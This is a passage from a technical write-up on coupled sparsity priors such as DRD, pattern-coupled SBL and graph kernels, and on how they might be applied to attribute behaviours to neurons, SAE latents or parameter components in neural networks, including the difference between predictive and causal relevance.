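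The sparsity comes from the negative mean b. The last column of the table uses the most probable value of u under the prior with b = −8 and ρ = 36. The evidence from a group must now be strong enough to raise u from −8, which for four weights requires their squares to sum to more than about 9.1. Four irrelevant weights exceed this about 6% of the time. The real-looking cluster has a sum of 10.6, so the model keeps it. If each weight had its own variance under the same prior, a weight would need an estimate above 2.19 to be kept, and the model would drop the whole cluster.

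How much pooling helps depends on whether neighbouring weights are in fact relevant together. If four neighbours each have a true effect of 1.5 standard errors, the pooled model keeps them about 69% of the time, while a model with separate variances and the same 6% false-positive rate keeps each one only 35% of the time. If one weight has a true effect of three standard errors and its three neighbours have none, the pooled model still keeps the group 69% of the time, including the three irrelevant weights. Separate variances would keep the relevant weight 87% of the time.

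DRD is more flexible than this example because it learns the length scale l from the data, and l can be short if relevant weights do not cluster. But it learns only one l for the whole set of weights, so that value has to be a compromise when some relevant weights cluster and others stand alone.

### Fitting the model

For a fixed u, the posterior over the weights has the same formula as in ARD. To find u, Wu and colleagues maximise

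log p(y | u) − ½(u − b**1**)ᵀK⁻¹(u − b**1**).

The first term is ARD's log evidence. The second penalises values of u that are far from b or that change abruptly between neighbours. Updating one variance at a time is inefficient because this penalty keeps it close to its neighbours' current values. Dependent relevance determination therefore updates all of u at once with a quasi-Newton method, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the function's curvature as it runs.

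The hyperparameters are harder to learn. Their marginal likelihood is an average over every possible u, and this integral has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over u with a Gaussian that has the same peak, m, and the same curvature there. Up to a constant, this gives

log p(y | b, ρ, l, σ²) ≈ log p(y | m) + log p(m) − ½ log|Γ + K⁻¹|,

where Γ is the curvature of −log p(y | u) at m. The last term favours broad peaks, which contain more probability than narrow peaks of the same height. The algorithm finds m, computes Γ, adjusts the hyperparameters while holding m and Γ fixed, and starts again. Each hyperparameter can change by at most 20% per round, because the approximation is accurate only near the current settings.

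The search for m can also stop at a poor local peak. Wipf and Nagarajan met this problem in ARD and replaced the complexity term with a tangent plane. Once the variances are written as exp(uⱼ), the complexity term is convex in u and causes no trouble, but the fit term is not convex. It is, however, a concave function of the inverse variances exp(−uⱼ), so a tangent plane can replace it instead. This gives a convex relaxation with two alternating steps, starting from zⱼ = 1:

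1. Choose u to minimise Σzⱼexp(−uⱼ) + ½ log|C| + ½(u − b**1**)ᵀK⁻¹(u − b**1**), where C is the covariance of y as before.
2. Set zⱼ to the slope of the fit term, which works out as half the squared posterior mean, μⱼ²/2.

A weight with a large estimate gets a large zⱼ, which penalises a small variance more heavily in the next round. The procedure converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. Each round takes longer than a round of the standard method, but Wu and colleagues found that the procedure needed fewer rounds and sometimes avoided bad solutions.

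Their third option is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples of u and the hyperparameters from the posterior and averages the resulting weights. This accounts for uncertainty about the variances, which ARD ignores. But u and the length scale l constrain each other so tightly that a simple sampler barely moves, since a smooth u implies a long l and vice versa. To avoid this, they write u = b**1** + Ls, where LLᵀ = K, and sample s, whose entries are independent under the prior.

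In the NIPS reviews, a reviewer of the 2014 draft complained that the method had become "an approximation to an approximation" and asked how this affected the model's uncertainty. The response was that sampling could check the Laplace approximation. In the extended paper, sampling and the Laplace approximation recovered the weights about equally well under smooth-DRD. This answers the question for the weight estimates but is weaker evidence about their error bars.

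Memory and computing time are a bigger obstacle for neural networks. The Laplace method uses a p × p matrix of second derivatives, so its memory use grows as p² and its running time as p³. For the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50, the matrix has 516 million entries and fills about 4 gigabytes. For 16 million SAE latents, it would fill about 2 petabytes.

Wu and colleagues reduce the computation with a Fourier transform. A smooth u has almost no high frequencies, so they optimise only the p_f low-frequency coefficients. For 4,000 weights in a row with l = 100, dropping every frequency whose prior variance is less than a millionth of the largest leaves 67 coefficients, and p_f³ is about 200,000 times smaller than p³. MCMC takes time proportional to n²p_f per sample, but it needs a warm-up period and many samples, so it is usually slower overall. The Fourier shortcut works when the weights lie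 on a regular grid and the bumps are wide, but a network's components may not have such a grid.

All of these methods also assume Gaussian noise, which allows the average over the weights to be computed exactly. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model refused a request, are better modelled with a different likelihood, which requires a further approximation. Wu and colleagues left this extension to future work.

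### Simulated data

In the 2014 paper, Wu and colleagues simulated 1,600 weights on a two-dimensional grid, designed to resemble brain data, and compared DRD with ARD, the lasso, the group lasso and the elastic net (which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties). DRD had the lowest prediction error with both 215 and 800 samples. ARD did poorly with 215 samples but came second with 800, ahead of the group lasso. Coupling helps most when samples are scarce, because with more data ARD can find the pattern without using information from neighbouring weights.

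For the extended paper, Wu and colleagues ran 320 experiments with 500 to 4,000 weights, 100 to 400 training samples and noise variances from 1 to 50. They scored each method on how well it recovered the weights, predicted new outputs, and separated zero from non-zero weights. Smooth-DRD did best on all three. A method that assumes smoothness without sparsity was strongly competitive on the first two but much worse on the third, because it left small fluctuations where the weights should have been zero. Plain DRD recovered the weights about as well as TV-L1, a lasso with an extra penalty on differences between neighbours, and better than ARD and the ordinary lasso. Under DRD, MCMC was slightly worse than Laplace at finding the non-zero weights, because averaging over samples gave zero weights non-zero estimates.

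The true weights in these experiments were drawn from the smooth-DRD prior itself. In the MCMC runs, even the prior on b was centred at −10, close to the true value of −8. The experiments show that the algorithms work when their assumptions are correct, and that ignoring real structure makes the estimates worse. They don't test how DRD behaves when relevant weights are scattered.

A further test used data that did not come from the DRD prior. Of 500 weights, k were non-zero, placed in contiguous blocks at random positions, with values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The weights were measured with n random measurements without noise. The test varied k and n to find the phase transition, the boundary between settings where a method always recovers the weights and settings where it always fails. A method counted as recovering the weights if its R² was above 0.95 in all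 ten trials.

DRD succeeded once there were roughly as many measurements as non-zero weights, even when those weights were split into ten blocks. This is about as good as possible for independent values, because finding k unknown values takes k measurements even if their positions are known. The lasso needed more measurements than DRD. With 100 non-zero weights out of 500, the standard theory gives about 255 measurements for the lasso, compared with about 100 for DRD. When the values within a block varied smoothly, smooth-DRD succeeded with fewer measurements than non-zero weights, because smooth values carry less information than independent ones.

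This is better evidence for DRD, but the comparison did not include ARD. In principle ARD could match DRD here, because once n exceeds k, the true weights in a noiseless problem are almost certainly the sparsest exact solution and therefore ARD's global optimum. Some of DRD's advantage over the lasso may come from its ARD-like penalty, and we can't tell from this test how much comes from coupling. The test also used the easiest case, in which the nonzero weights really were grouped in blocks and the columns of X were nearly uncorrelated.

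### Brain imaging

Wu and colleagues compared DRD directly with ARD on real data in their 2014 paper. They used functional MRI scans of 215 healthy adults doing a reasoning task to predict each person's score on a separate test of fluid intelligence. The regression used one image per person, averaged over three adjacent slices of the brain. In five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the people and testing on the rest), DRD had the lowest error and its weights formed a few clear clusters. ARD's weights were noisy, and it predicted less accurately than the lasso and elastic net. The group lasso predicted slightly better than those two, but it added blocks of weights that looked like noise.

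The extended paper uses the lasso, TV-L1 and GraphNet as baselines on three larger tasks. GraphNet combines a sparsity penalty with one that favours similar weights at neighbouring voxels.

| Task | Data | Voxels | Outcome to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 768 scans from 16 people | 33,177 | Possible gain from a gamble | DRD best at nearly every training size |
| Age | 403 people | 129,081 | Age | DRD and smooth-DRD about equal, both ahead of the baselines |
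| Visual recognition | 90 to 126 training scans per person and pair, 6 people | 24,083 | Which of two kinds of object the person saw | Smooth-DRD best for most of the 28 pairs, DRD second |

In the gambling task, Wu and colleagues trained on some participants and tested on the others. Accuracy was low for every method, which they attribute to a weak signal and differences between brains. DRD outperformed the other methods most clearly with the largest training set. The age data had much less noise because each person had three or four scans. For visual recognition, they coded the two kinds of object as −1 and 1 and fitted these labels by squared error, although they note a likelihood for binary outcomes would have been more appropriate.

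These good results from quite different tasks support the idea that relevant voxels cluster. But the method used was simpler than the full DRD procedure. With 33,177 voxels in the gambling task, the Laplace approximation was intractable, so Wu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by five-fold cross-validation and then found the most probable u. Cross-validation selects for accurate prediction, which is not the same as finding the right voxels. The brain tasks are therefore evidence for the prior, but they provide little evidence about learning b, ρ and l from the marginal likelihood.

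The weights in the gambling task were not exactly zero either, because under DRD a very negative u makes a prior variance tiny but never zero. To draw their map of the brain, Wu and colleagues removed weights smaller than 0.004, about 12% of the largest weight. This did not affect the predictions, but a list of relevant voxels would have depended on the cutoff, as it does with ARD.

The maps made anatomical sense. When predicting age, DRD gave large weights to the thalamus and basal ganglia, which change in Alzheimer's disease, a condition that a quarter of the participants had. When distinguishing houses from bottles, it gave positive weights to an area that responds to places and negative weights to one that responds to objects. The baselines' maps were less clear in some of these areas. DRD's agreement with known anatomy is reassuring, but it is easy to mistake weights that predict well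 for causes. Neural networks also have no established anatomy to check such maps against.

### Other ways to couple variances

The oldest approach is to fix the groups in advance, as MacKay's original ARD did with the weights from each input. The group lasso does it by minimising

‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ‖w_g‖,

where w_g contains the weights in group g. Since the penalty applies to the length of the whole vector w_g, a group enters or leaves the model together.

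Both methods work well if the groups are right, but if a boundary cuts through a cluster, they can remove real effects. In the example of four weights, suppose that 0.9 and 1.6 fall into a group with 0.3 and −0.5 from outside the cluster. The squares average 0.93, so the shared variance is zero and the whole group is removed, including the 1.6 that ARD would have kept. DRD has no fixed boundaries and doesn't require the number of clusters to be specified. An earlier method by Park and Pillow, automatic locality determination, learned the location of a cluster but could find only one, because it gave the prior variances the shape of a single Gaussian bump.

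Signal-processing researchers have developed a cheaper kind of coupling under the name of sparse Bayesian learning (SBL), their usual term for ARD. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *Pattern-Coupled Sparse Bayesian Learning for Recovery of Block-Sparse Signals*, arrange the weights in a row and give each one a hyperparameter αᵢ. The prior variance of weight i depends on its own hyperparameter and those of its two neighbours:

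vᵢ = 1/(αᵢ + βαᵢ₋₁ + βαᵢ₊₁).

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives ordinary ARD. If a neighbour's hyperparameter is very large, the weight's own variance is small too. The coupling leaves no closed form for the best hyperparameters, so they use an approximate update:

αᵢ ← 1/(½ωᵢ + 10⁻⁴),  ωᵢ = sᵢ + βsᵢ₋₁ + βsᵢ₊₁,

where sᵢ = μᵢ² + Mᵢᵢ is the posterior average of the squared weight. ARD's EM update uses sᵢ alone. Pattern coupling therefore needs no Gaussian process and no matrix of second derivatives, and the remaining cost is that of computing the posterior, as in ARD. But it links only immediate neighbours, and the user has to choose β.

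Zhang, Zhu and Xia (2025), in *SPP-SBL*, argue that the real limitation is using the same β everywhere. Each update mixes in the neighbours' squared weights, so a zero weight next to a cluster picks up some of the cluster's magnitude, and their plots of posterior variance show clusters spilling over their edges as a result. SPP-SBL instead learns a separate βᵢ for each link between neighbours, along with the other hyperparameters. Each update of βᵢ requires solving a cubic equation, which they prove has exactly one positive solution under their prior. Most of the learned values settled near a common level, with departures where the signal changed. Changing a single shared β from 0.5 to 5 made little difference, so the differences in β between links matter more than its overall level.

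They compared SPP-SBL with ten other methods on three kinds of simulated signal, with 500 trials each. The first had 162 weights, with 40 non-zero in four blocks. The second also had 162 weights, with 25 non-zero in three clusters and five on their own. In the third, a random process switched between zero and non-zero along a row of 512 weights, producing blocks about 25 weights long. The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the signal's squared size for five of the methods. A-EBSBL is a variant of pattern coupling that adds up neighbouring variances instead of the α hyperparameters.

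| Method | Blocks | Clusters and isolated weights | Random chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBL (ARD) | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.286 |
| Group lasso | 0.149 | 0.234 | 0.167 |
| Pattern-coupled SBL | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| A-EBSBL | 0.095 | 0.132 | 0.358 |
| SPP-SBL | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.044 |

Coupling usually helped, but a poor choice of coupling can be worse than none, which matters for attribution. The group lasso did worse than plain SBL when some of the non-zero weights stood alone, and A-EBSBL did worse than plain SBL on the chain. Adding variances lets one relevant neighbour raise a weight's variance, which may be too permissive. A-EBSBL also did badly at identifying the non-zero weights in the chain. The overlap between its list and the true one was 15% of their union, compared with 22% for plain SBL and 71% for SPP-SBL.

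Zhang and colleagues did not test DRD, but it may have a similar problem at edges, because a smooth u cannot drop sharply where a cluster ends. SPP-SBL handles edges better, but it currently works only for weights arranged in a row. Zhang and colleagues leave extensions to two or more dimensions for future work. DRD can use locations in any number of dimensions, as the brain tasks show.

Another option is to couple the probability that each weight is non-zero. Wu and colleagues name two models of this kind, by Engelhardt and Adams and by Andersen and colleagues, as the closest to DRD. Both start from the spike-and-slab prior. In Engelhardt and Adams's version, a Gaussian process raises or lowers the probability of the slab across neighbouring weights. The earlier estimate of 1.5 became much more credible when its starting probability rose from 10% to 50%. Relevant neighbours could supply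 that increase, but an isolated estimate of the same size would not receive it.

For attribution, a probability for each component is easier to use than DRD's small variances. Computation is again the difficulty, and coupling adds to it because the weights must be inferred jointly even when the columns are orthogonal. Engelhardt and Adams applied their model to genomic data and based the coupling on similarity between features, so the features don't need positions in space.

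## What could count as a region in a neural network

DRD computes its kernel from the distances between weights, which in a brain scan come from the voxels' coordinates. A neuron has only an index, its row in a weight matrix, and the order of the rows is arbitrary. To use DRD on a network, a researcher has to choose another distance, and that choice determines which components count as a region.

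### Neurons have no order

An MLP layer with m neurons computes

f(x) = W_out g(W_in x),

where g applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Because g treats every entry alike, g(Pa) = Pg(a). Since PᵀP = I,

(W_out Pᵀ) g(P W_in x) = W_out PᵀP g(W_in x) = W_out g(W_in x).

Reordering the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way therefore doesn't change the output for any input. The layer has m! equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. The same argument applies to the filters in a convolutional layer, the attention heads in a layer and the latents of an SAE.

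A kernel over the neuron index would give neighbours such as neurons 7 and 8 similar prior variances, so the results would depend on how the neurons are ordered. In the earlier DRD example, one group of four estimates was 2.0, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.6, and the other was 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2. The first group stayed in the model because its squares sum to 10.6, above the cutoff of about 9.1. If the neurons were reordered so that 2.0, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3 came first, the two sums would be 6.3 and 6.1, and the model would prune all eight weights, even though reordering doesn't change what the network computes.

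A usable distance between neurons has to come from properties that stay with each neuron when the neurons are reordered, such as its weights, activations or connections. Unlike the neurons within a layer, the layers themselves and the tokens in a prompt have a fixed order, although correlation across token positions causes other problems.

### Six candidate distances

The simplest distance comes from the architecture. Two components are neighbours if they share a layer or a head, on the assumption that components in the same layer or head tend to be relevant or irrelevant together. The kernel can add ρ₁ for a shared layer and ρ₂ for a shared head. Alternatively, the layer number can serve as DRD's location χ, which makes relevance vary smoothly with depth. The assumption fails if a network spreads one mechanism over several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et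 al., 2025) gives the example of the knowledge that the sky is blue, which a network might store in neurons scattered across many layers.

A distance based on directions assumes that components writing similar vectors matter for the same behaviours. For SAE latents, the usual measure is the cosine between decoder rows dᵢ and dⱼ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends the decoder over the encoder because decoder weights define what a latent writes, while encoder weights act as gates. An MLP neuron also has an output direction, since it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so these vectors can also be compared between layers.

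For vectors of length one, ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² = 2 − 2cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), so the directions can serve as locations in DRD's original kernel:

Kᵢⱼ = ρ exp(−(1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))/l²).

With l = 0.5, two latents with a cosine of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.30 in u, compared with 0.02 for perpendicular ones. But most latents are nearly perpendicular. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.0007 in a dictionary of 4,608 latents for a biology model. In language models, even nearest neighbours seldom have very high cosines, although *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that their cosines were well above those of random directions.

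Distances also depend on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared latents that detect words with particular opening letters, such as "ac" or "ak". Their median cosine was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. In the larger dictionary, the kernel would treat these latents as unrelated, although they are obviously related.

Another approach is to link latents that tend to fire together. If latent i fires in a share pᵢ of text blocks and both latents fire in a share pᵢⱼ, the phi coefficient is

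φᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so a matrix of phi coefficients is already a valid kernel. It can reveal groups that don't show up when latents are compared by direction. For example, the biology latents with almost perpendicular directions formed coherent modules when linked by co-firing.

But phi misses latents that are alternatives to each other. Suppose two latents each fire in 1% of blocks. If each fires in half of the other's blocks, phi is 0.49. If they never fire together, as might happen with latents for Monday and Tuesday, phi is −0.01, about the same as for unrelated latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that this case is common. Networks represent concepts such as weekdays, ages and temperatures along curves, and SAEs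 often cover a curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it.

To find these groups, they fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of latents a coupling Jᵢⱼ, and looked for strong couplings of either sign. In synthetic data with known curves, the couplings grouped the latents correctly. They concluded that similar directions are not always enough to find such groups. For DRD, the absolute value of the coupling may therefore be a better link than phi.

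Connection strength is a more causal measure. Using it assumes that components on the same pathway matter together. Arora and colleagues compute how strongly one neuron connects to another by replacing the network's nonlinear operations with linear ones that match them on a given input, then following gradients backwards. The strengths change with the input, so a kernel would need to average them over many prompts.

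Ablation can measure connections too. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed one latent's contribution to an MLP's output in the small language model Pythia-160M and recorded the change in latents after that layer. Each case also involved a latent that was active before the layer. They found 38,125 strong effects, and in 88% of them neither earlier latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the affected one. Strong effects occurred in 14.5% of all cases, but in 70% of those where the ablated latent did have a cosine that high. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a connection, but the lack of one is poor evidence that two latents are unconnected. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, the share of strong effects without a high cosine was lower, at 54%.

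In a hierarchical dictionary, a parent latent might stand for animals and its children for dogs and cats. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points, so a child concept is a subset of its parent. The overlap coefficient is a suitable measure of this relation. It is the number of times both latents fire together divided by the number of times the rarer one fires. If a parent fires 1,000 times and a child 50 times, always together with the parent, the overlap is 1. Jaccard similarity, which divides by the number of times either latent fires, would be only 0.05. The overlap coefficient can fail to detect the relation because of absorption, where the parent stops firing on cases that the child already covers. If the dictionary comes with an explicit tree, we can avoid this problem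 by making each latent's u the sum of independent random values along its path from the root, so that siblings share all but the last value.

The remaining option compares each component with itself on different prompts. The model then has one weight for each component on each prompt, and the kernel couples a component's variances across similar prompts. This requires no measure of distance between components, but it assumes that the network uses the same components for similar prompts.

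### From links to a kernel

Several of these measures provide links between components but no coordinates. A graph kernel can use the links directly. Let aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the strength of the link between components i and j, let A be the matrix of these strengths, and let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and for any u,

uᵀLu = Σ aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²,

where the sum counts each pair once. This quantity is large when strongly linked components have very different values of u. The diffusion kernel replaces DRD's spatial kernel with

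K = ρ exp(−tL).

If heat started at component i and spread along the links for a time t, Kᵢⱼ would be proportional to the heat that reached j. On a regular grid with links of strength 1, K approaches the Gaussian shape of DRD's original kernel, with l = √(2t). Reordering the neurons reorders K in the same way, so the result no longer depends on how the neurons are numbered.

Suppose three neurons have links of strength 1 to each other and a fourth has no links. The correlation in u between any two of the linked neurons is 0.54 at t = 0.5 and 0.86 at t = 1. The fourth neuron's correlation with them is always zero. The links also lower the prior variance of u, which at t = 0.5 is 0.48ρ for each linked neuron and ρ for the isolated one. Rescaling K to give every component of u the same variance removes this side effect.

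For a large network, it is cheaper to put the links straight into DRD's penalty on u:

(1/2ρ) Σ(uⱼ − b)² + (λ/2) Σ aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)².

The first sum pulls each uⱼ towards b, and the second pulls linked components towards each other. With λ = 0 the variances are independent. If each of 16 million latents has 20 links, the penalty needs at most 320 million link strengths, whereas the full kernel has 256 trillion entries. But learning ρ and λ with the Laplace approximation would still require DRD's large matrix of second derivatives. Wu and colleagues tested DRD only with spatial distances, so their results don't show how well either version would work.

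### Do relevant components cluster?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared two of these distances. They took about 16,000 latents from the middle of Gemma-2-2b and divided them into a few groups, called lobes, based on which ones fired within the same 256 tokens. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics. They then grouped the latents again by the cosines of their decoder directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance.

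That figure rules out chance, but with 16,000 latents even a fairly weak relationship could produce it. The lobes are also very coarse. Each of the two lobes contains roughly half the latents, whereas a region useful for attribution might contain ten or a hundred.

The training data may explain why such clusters form. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to represent which words occur in passages of internet text, and found that correlations between words can produce clusters of related meaning. In the earlier toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that rarely occur together tended to share a small subspace, often pointing in opposite directions. The cosine kernel above would treat features pointing in opposite directions as even less alike than perpendicular ones. Like phi, it would therefore miss latents that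 are alternatives to each other.

None of this work shows that the components relevant to one behaviour are clustered together. Arora and colleagues come closer to addressing this. They tested subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". A circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the choice. With a circuit of about 200, the model still performed the behaviour almost perfectly when they set all other neurons to their average activations. Setting the circuit's neurons to their averages instead almost eliminated the behaviour. This is strong evidence for sparsity but not for region sparsity, because the neurons could be scattered anywhere in the network.

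The best support for clustering comes from factual recall. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The neurons are close in meaning, but a kernel would still need a way to measure that closeness.

Li and Subramani (2026) test coupling across prompts more directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components by attribution score as that prompt's circuit, then checked which components recurred in at least half the prompts. They repeated this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and with two sizes of component.

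| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The last two rows compare the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own recurring components with the average lost by ablating those of other tasks. Heads and blocks recur reliably, so coupling across prompts would suit them, but largely the same ones matter for every task. Neurons are much more task-specific but recur much less. The same was true of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B.

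The low figure for neurons is compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found. In a model with 300,000 neurons, a 10% circuit contains 30,000, and 3.9% of those is still about 1,200. Ablating the recurring neurons also reduced accuracy considerably on most tasks. The circuits seem to have a small stable core and a large remainder that changes from prompt to prompt. A kernel that couples every neuron equally across prompts would suit the core but not the remainder.

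Some apparent clustering may come from the attribution method. For heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined members, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. A region that appears under only one method is weak evidence about the network.

### Neurons, latents or parameter components

The choice of unit determines which distances are available and how stable they are. One advantage of neurons is that the network defines them. Cammarata argues that they are also more coherent than they seemed. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image model, with ordinary architectural improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also says that neurons that seem to mix topics have often started detecting related things as well. For example, one neuron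 that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata also found that a neuron for cars in a small network becomes several neurons for specific kinds of car in a larger one. If this is typical, a property that needs one weight in a small network needs a cluster of weights in a large one, which would make coupling more useful as networks grow.

Others dispute how sparse neurons are. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token by design. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. These figures weaken the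 case for assuming that very few neurons matter, although they concern next-token prediction in general, and a narrow behaviour may need far fewer.

SAE latents are less stable units. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between SAEs with different random starting points and found that the matches get worse as dictionaries grow. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that one reason is that different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. If so, a group of latents may reappear in a second dictionary even if its individual members do not. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another problem, in which a latent's decoder direction matches a true feature but the latent almost never fires because other latents become active instead. A kernel based on directions would still count such latents as neighbours.

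*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proposes singular vectors as units within attention heads, which have no neurons. The vectors come from decomposing the matrix that determines where a head attends. In a toy model with known features, they lined up with the features the head responded to. The evidence from the language models GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect. Comparing these units requires a distance other than cosine, because the singular vectors on each side of the decomposition are perpendicular to each other.

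Parameter decomposition changes the unit more radically, by splitting all of a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. In the method of Braun and colleagues, training favours simple components and the use of as few as possible on any one input. A component can span many neurons and layers. In three toy models, the method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors, including some that spanned layers, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to scale up. Linsefors cites a more recent decomposition method, VPD, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons.

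If a parameter component already combines the scattered neurons of one mechanism, the mechanism needs only one weight in the regression, and plain ARD might be enough. DRD is more useful when the units are smaller than the mechanisms and some measurement shows which units belong together.

### What a wrong kernel does

Suppose that 30 of a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters matter, each with a true effect of three standard errors, and that the columns of X are orthogonal. We can judge each filter alone, or pool filters in groups of ten and keep or drop each group according to its sum of squares. To make the comparison fair, we set the cutoffs so that a filter or group with no real effect survives one time in 1,000. The expected results are:

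| Grouping | Relevant filters kept (of 30) | Irrelevant filters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Each filter alone | 12 | 23 |
| Right groups: the 30 fill three groups | 30 | 23 |
| Wrong groups: the 30 are in 30 different groups | 3 | 47 |

Pooling finds all 30 relevant filters when the groups are right, but wrong groups make it prune 27 of them, because nine irrelevant neighbours dilute each relevant filter's effect. Any relevant filter it still keeps brings its nine neighbours with it, which doubles the number of false positives. These neighbours would look convincing in a report because they would form a tidy region around a filter that matters.

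DRD is less rigid than these groups because it learns its length scale, and a combined kernel would add more protection:

K = ρ₀I + ρ₁K₁ + ρ₂K₂ + …

Here K₁ and K₂ could come from directions and co-firing, and the term ρ₀I gives each component a part of u that it shares with no other, so an isolated component can still stand out. Maximising the marginal likelihood over the ρ's would shrink the contribution of an unhelpful kernel, much as ARD shrinks an unhelpful weight. But with few runs, there may not be enough data to distinguish a good kernel from a bad one. A simple check is to repeatedly shuffle the components' positions in the kernel and refit the model. If the model predicts new ablations no better with the real kernel than with the shuffled ones, the kernel's regions should not influence the list of relevant components.

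## Predicting a behaviour and causing it

A well-chosen kernel only helps to estimate regression weights, and a large weight can mean different things. A feature has predictive relevance if knowing its activation improves predictions of the behaviour. It has causal relevance if changing its activation can change the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour cannot occur without it.

Suppose a language model refuses a request whenever latent A or latent B is active, and both are active on dangerous requests. Latent C is active on every prompt, and the model cannot refuse without it. Latent D is also active on dangerous requests, but no later layer uses it.

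| Latent | Predicts refusal | Changing it can change refusal | Refusal needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (and B) | Yes | Yes, by switching it on in a harmless prompt | No, the other is enough |
| C | No, it is always active | Yes, by switching it off | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |

ARD fitted to recorded activations would miss C, because a constant column cannot explain why some prompts lead to refusal and others don't. It also could not distinguish A or B from D, because all three fire on the same prompts.

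### What recorded activations leave open

ARD's evidence depends only on X and y. If two networks have the same activations and outputs on the recorded prompts, ARD gives them the same weights, even if they would respond differently to an intervention.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for any score computed from recordings. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the recorded activation vectors and F the function that the later layers compute from them. Choose a direction ζ perpendicular to every difference xᵢ − x₁, and define

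F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁).

The functions F_ζ and F are equal on every recorded prompt, so no correlation, significance test or ARD weight computed from those prompts can distinguish them. But adding a vector Δ to the activations changes F_ζ by ζᵀΔ more than it changes F. Unless Δ is a linear combination of the recorded differences, ζᵀΔ can take any value, depending on ζ, so the recordings do not determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

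More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in new directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11 with the same answer and length, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations differed. A larger sample would cover more directions, but not the separate directions of features that always vary together.

Regression weights equal causal effects under strict conditions. The outcome must be the network's own output, and the recordings must include every activation that feeds into the later layers. Those activations must vary in every direction, the later layers must be linear, and there must be enough prompts to make the prior's influence negligible.

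Recording more layers can also lead ARD to prune a latent that affects the behaviour. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, call a feature relevant for decoding if it still carries information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Suppose an early latent affects refusal only through a later one. If the regression includes both, the early latent adds no information, so its weight is zero and ARD prunes it, even though ablating it would change the model's refusals.

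The opposite error, mistaking a predictor for a cause, requires an unrecorded component, H, that drives both latent 1 and the behaviour. Latent 1 then predicts the behaviour because it reflects H. If latent 2 also feeds into latent 1, knowing latent 2 makes it easier to infer H from latent 1, so both latents are relevant for decoding the behaviour even though neither causes it.

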